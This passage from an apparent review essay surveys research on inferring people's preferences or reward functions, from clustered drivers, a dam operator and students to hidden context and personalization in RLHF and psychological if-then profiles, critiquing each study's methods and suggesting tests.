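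Snoswell and colleagues report that 85 to 90 per cent of drivers prefer roads with higher speed limits, and that the remaining reward functions favour the eastern suburbs or roads other than highways. But the method sorts trips rather than drivers. They note that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or fastest route, in which case the reward function reflects the passenger's preference. The trips grouped under a preference for the eastern suburbs might also just be trips to the east. They compared different starting points for EM, but did not compare a model with three reward functions to a model with one.

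Other researchers used the method of Ramponi and colleagues to group ten people driving on a simulated highway. Each person drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds. The reward's three features were leaving the right-hand lane free, changing lanes, and the distance to the car in front. With four groups, three drivers who kept right and overtook slow cars formed one group, five who mostly cared about speed formed another, and the remaining two were each in a group alone. Adding more groups produced near copies of existing ones, which suggests that four were enough.

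The researchers also trained an artificial driver on each group's reward. It usually scored higher on that reward than the human drivers, but in one group it scored lowest because the training failed. A policy copied from one driver often failed to predict other drivers in the same group, even though they seemed to want the same things. Each driver had only one reward function, so the study can show differences between drivers but not changes in one driver from day to day. Fitting each driver's first and last 25 stretches separately would be a simple test of whether the differences between drivers last.

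The same researchers grouped Twitter users by what they seemed to want from retweeting. They collected 468,304 tweets and found three groups, including one made up mostly of commercial accounts. The data are weak because a decision not to retweet counts only if the user saw the tweet, and nobody had recorded which tweets users saw. The researchers assumed that users saw each tweet with a probability of 1 per cent, so most of the refusals in the data are simulated.

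Their third study comes closest to a value that depends on the situation. The operator of the dam on Lake Como, in Italy, has to prevent floods while saving enough water for farms downstream. The researchers divided the daily records from 1946 to 2010 into consecutive periods, each with its own reward weights. From 1960 to 1988, the weights were 0.47 on meeting water demand and 0.33 on avoiding floods. After a record flood in 1987, the weight on avoiding floods rose to 0.94 for 1989 to 2002. Severe droughts followed in 2003, 2005 and 2006, and from 2003 the weights were 0.59 on avoiding drought and 0.41 on meeting demand.

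These changes make sense, but other explanations also fit. The flood may have changed how likely the operator thought another flood was, not how bad they thought it would be. Several people presumably ran the dam over the 65 years, so a new period could mean a new operator. The researchers also warn that a badly designed reward usually puts all the weight on one feature, and a weight of 0.94 is close to that. The method gives every period new weights, so it doesn't test whether earlier weights return. If the flood weights of the 1990s predicted the operator's decisions after a later flood, that would be much stronger evidence of a situational value.

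### Students choosing how to learn

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studied university students who used a computer tutor for probability. Students could solve each problem themselves, read a worked solution, or share the work with the tutor. Islam kept the 53 of 128 students who had learned most and used EM to sort them into groups with different policies.

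With four groups, the model predicted 79.5 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 73.7 per cent with one. In a harder test, Islam trained the model on 24 students from 2021 and tested it on 29 from 2022. Accuracy was 74.5 per cent with five groups and 66.9 per cent with one. This suggests that some ways of using the tutor recur in new students. The same comparison on three sets of sepsis records gave mixed results.

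The evidence for the groups themselves is weaker. Their number rose from four to five when the training data shrank, and two of the five contained only two training students each, although the model used 142 features. The formula for assigning a student to a group uses all of that student's choices. If Islam assigned the test students this way, the predictions used the same choices they were meant to predict. Assigning the test students from their first few problems and predicting the rest would avoid this.

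The method also returns a policy for each group, but no reward function to inspect. The students may want different things, or want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues did infer rewards in *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using 17 simpler features. Islam says that students in such data may be trying to learn, to finish efficiently, or to do neither.

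A student's aims can also change during a session. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that divides sessions into segments and then groups the segments predicted choices better than one that assigns each student to a fixed group. As with the mice, better prediction does not show that the student wants different things in different segments.

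### Comparing answers

Developers of language models collect a different kind of evidence. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward function r to the choices:

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

This is the Boltzmann policy for a single choice between two options, with nothing to plan for afterwards. Like ordinary IRL, it assumes one reward function.

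Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when that assumption fails. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing or what they need the answer for. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

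Suppose that 100 people each compare every pair of three answers. Sixty are beginners, who rank the answers A, B, C. The other forty are experts, who rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B gets the highest reward because it has the most wins, even though 60 out of 100 people prefer A to B. The fitted model gives B a 58 per cent chance of beating A, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If we remove C, which everyone ranks below B, A gets the highest reward instead.

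This happens because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If people compare every pair equally often, an answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards put the answers in the same order as their actual wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this to a public data set in which some raters were instructed to judge how helpful answers were and others how harmless they were. A reward model that isn't given the instruction has to blend the two standards. Their alternative estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer, and a wide range suggests that some context may be missing. The hidden context here is the instruction, which is part of the situation because the same rater could have received either one.

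### Reward functions for different people

A natural response is to fit several reward functions. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this with a version of EM that assigns each person entirely to one reward function. They then train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They report that this raised the win rate for minority groups by over 33 per cent without worsening results for the majority.

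*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a continuous variable instead of groups. The design is much like Yu and colleagues', but it infers the variable from a few of a person's comparisons instead of a demonstration. Because the language-model experiments used simulated people with fixed preferences, they could not show what happens when someone's preferences depend on the situation.

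*LoRe* (2025) gives each person a fixed blend of a few shared reward functions, so a new person needs only a few new weights. *MiCRo* (2025) lets the blend depend on the context of the request. *LoRe* attributes differences to people and *MiCRo* attributes them to situations, so a good fit from either one doesn't establish which explanation is right.

In the example with three answers, the table of wins would look exactly the same if everyone were a beginner on 60 per cent of occasions and an expert on the rest, depending on the topic. To tell the two cases apart, we could ask each person to compare A and B twice. If the preferences belong to the people, everyone gives the same answer both times. If they vary independently between occasions, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of people do. The two comparisons must come from separate sittings, because otherwise a person's mood or task that day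 could be mistaken for a lasting preference.

We can also estimate how many comparisons each person has to make. Suppose there are two known reward functions, and people follow their own 80 per cent of the time on questions where the two disagree. Each such comparison provides 0.83 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about four comparisons. If the reward functions disagree on only one question in five, it takes about 18. Finding out which reward function a person uses in each of three situations would then take about 54. Learning the reward functions themselves takes more data, but that data can come from many people.

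### Do people's patterns repeat?

Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994), in *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior*, tested directly whether individuals respond to situations in a stable way. They studied 53 children at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Observers watched each child for more than 150 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

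Almost any child is more aggressive after teasing than after praise, so raw patterns would look stable even if the children did not differ from one another. The researchers therefore scored each child relative to the others in the same situation. One child might be unusually aggressive when an adult gives a warning but not when another child teases them, while a second child shows the reverse. The researchers call such a pattern an if-then profile. They split the occasions in half, computed each child's profile from each half, and correlated the two.

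The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression and lower for the other behaviours, down to about 0.2. With only five situations, the correlation for any one child is very unreliable, since two unrelated profiles would often correlate at 0.5 or more in either direction. The average over 53 children is much more reliable, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 if the profiles were unrelated. Profiles based on all the occasions instead of half would also be more reliable, and two such profiles would be expected to correlate at about 0.64. Children therefore differed in how their verbal aggression varied across situations, and these differences recurred.

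The study is limited evidence about values. The children stayed with the same people for six weeks, so a child who reacted strongly to teasing may have been teased by someone particularly cruel. A profile describes behaviour, and a child may react to a warning because they expect punishment, not because they want something different at that moment. Six weeks is also too short to show that a pattern lasts for years.

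Later studies found similar patterns in adults. Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008), in *Integrating Dispositions, Signatures, and the Interpersonal Domain*, asked adults to record their behaviour after social interactions. They found stable if-then profiles as well as stable differences in people's average behaviour. Smith, Shoda and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral Signatures at the Ballpark*, found stable profiles in youth baseball coaches, whose behaviour depended on whether their team was winning or losing. Observers can identify the context from the score, without looking at the coach, so these records would suit a context-conditional reward model. Researchers could use half of the games to fit separate rewards for when a coach's team is winning and when it is losing, then use them to predict the coach's behaviour in the rest.
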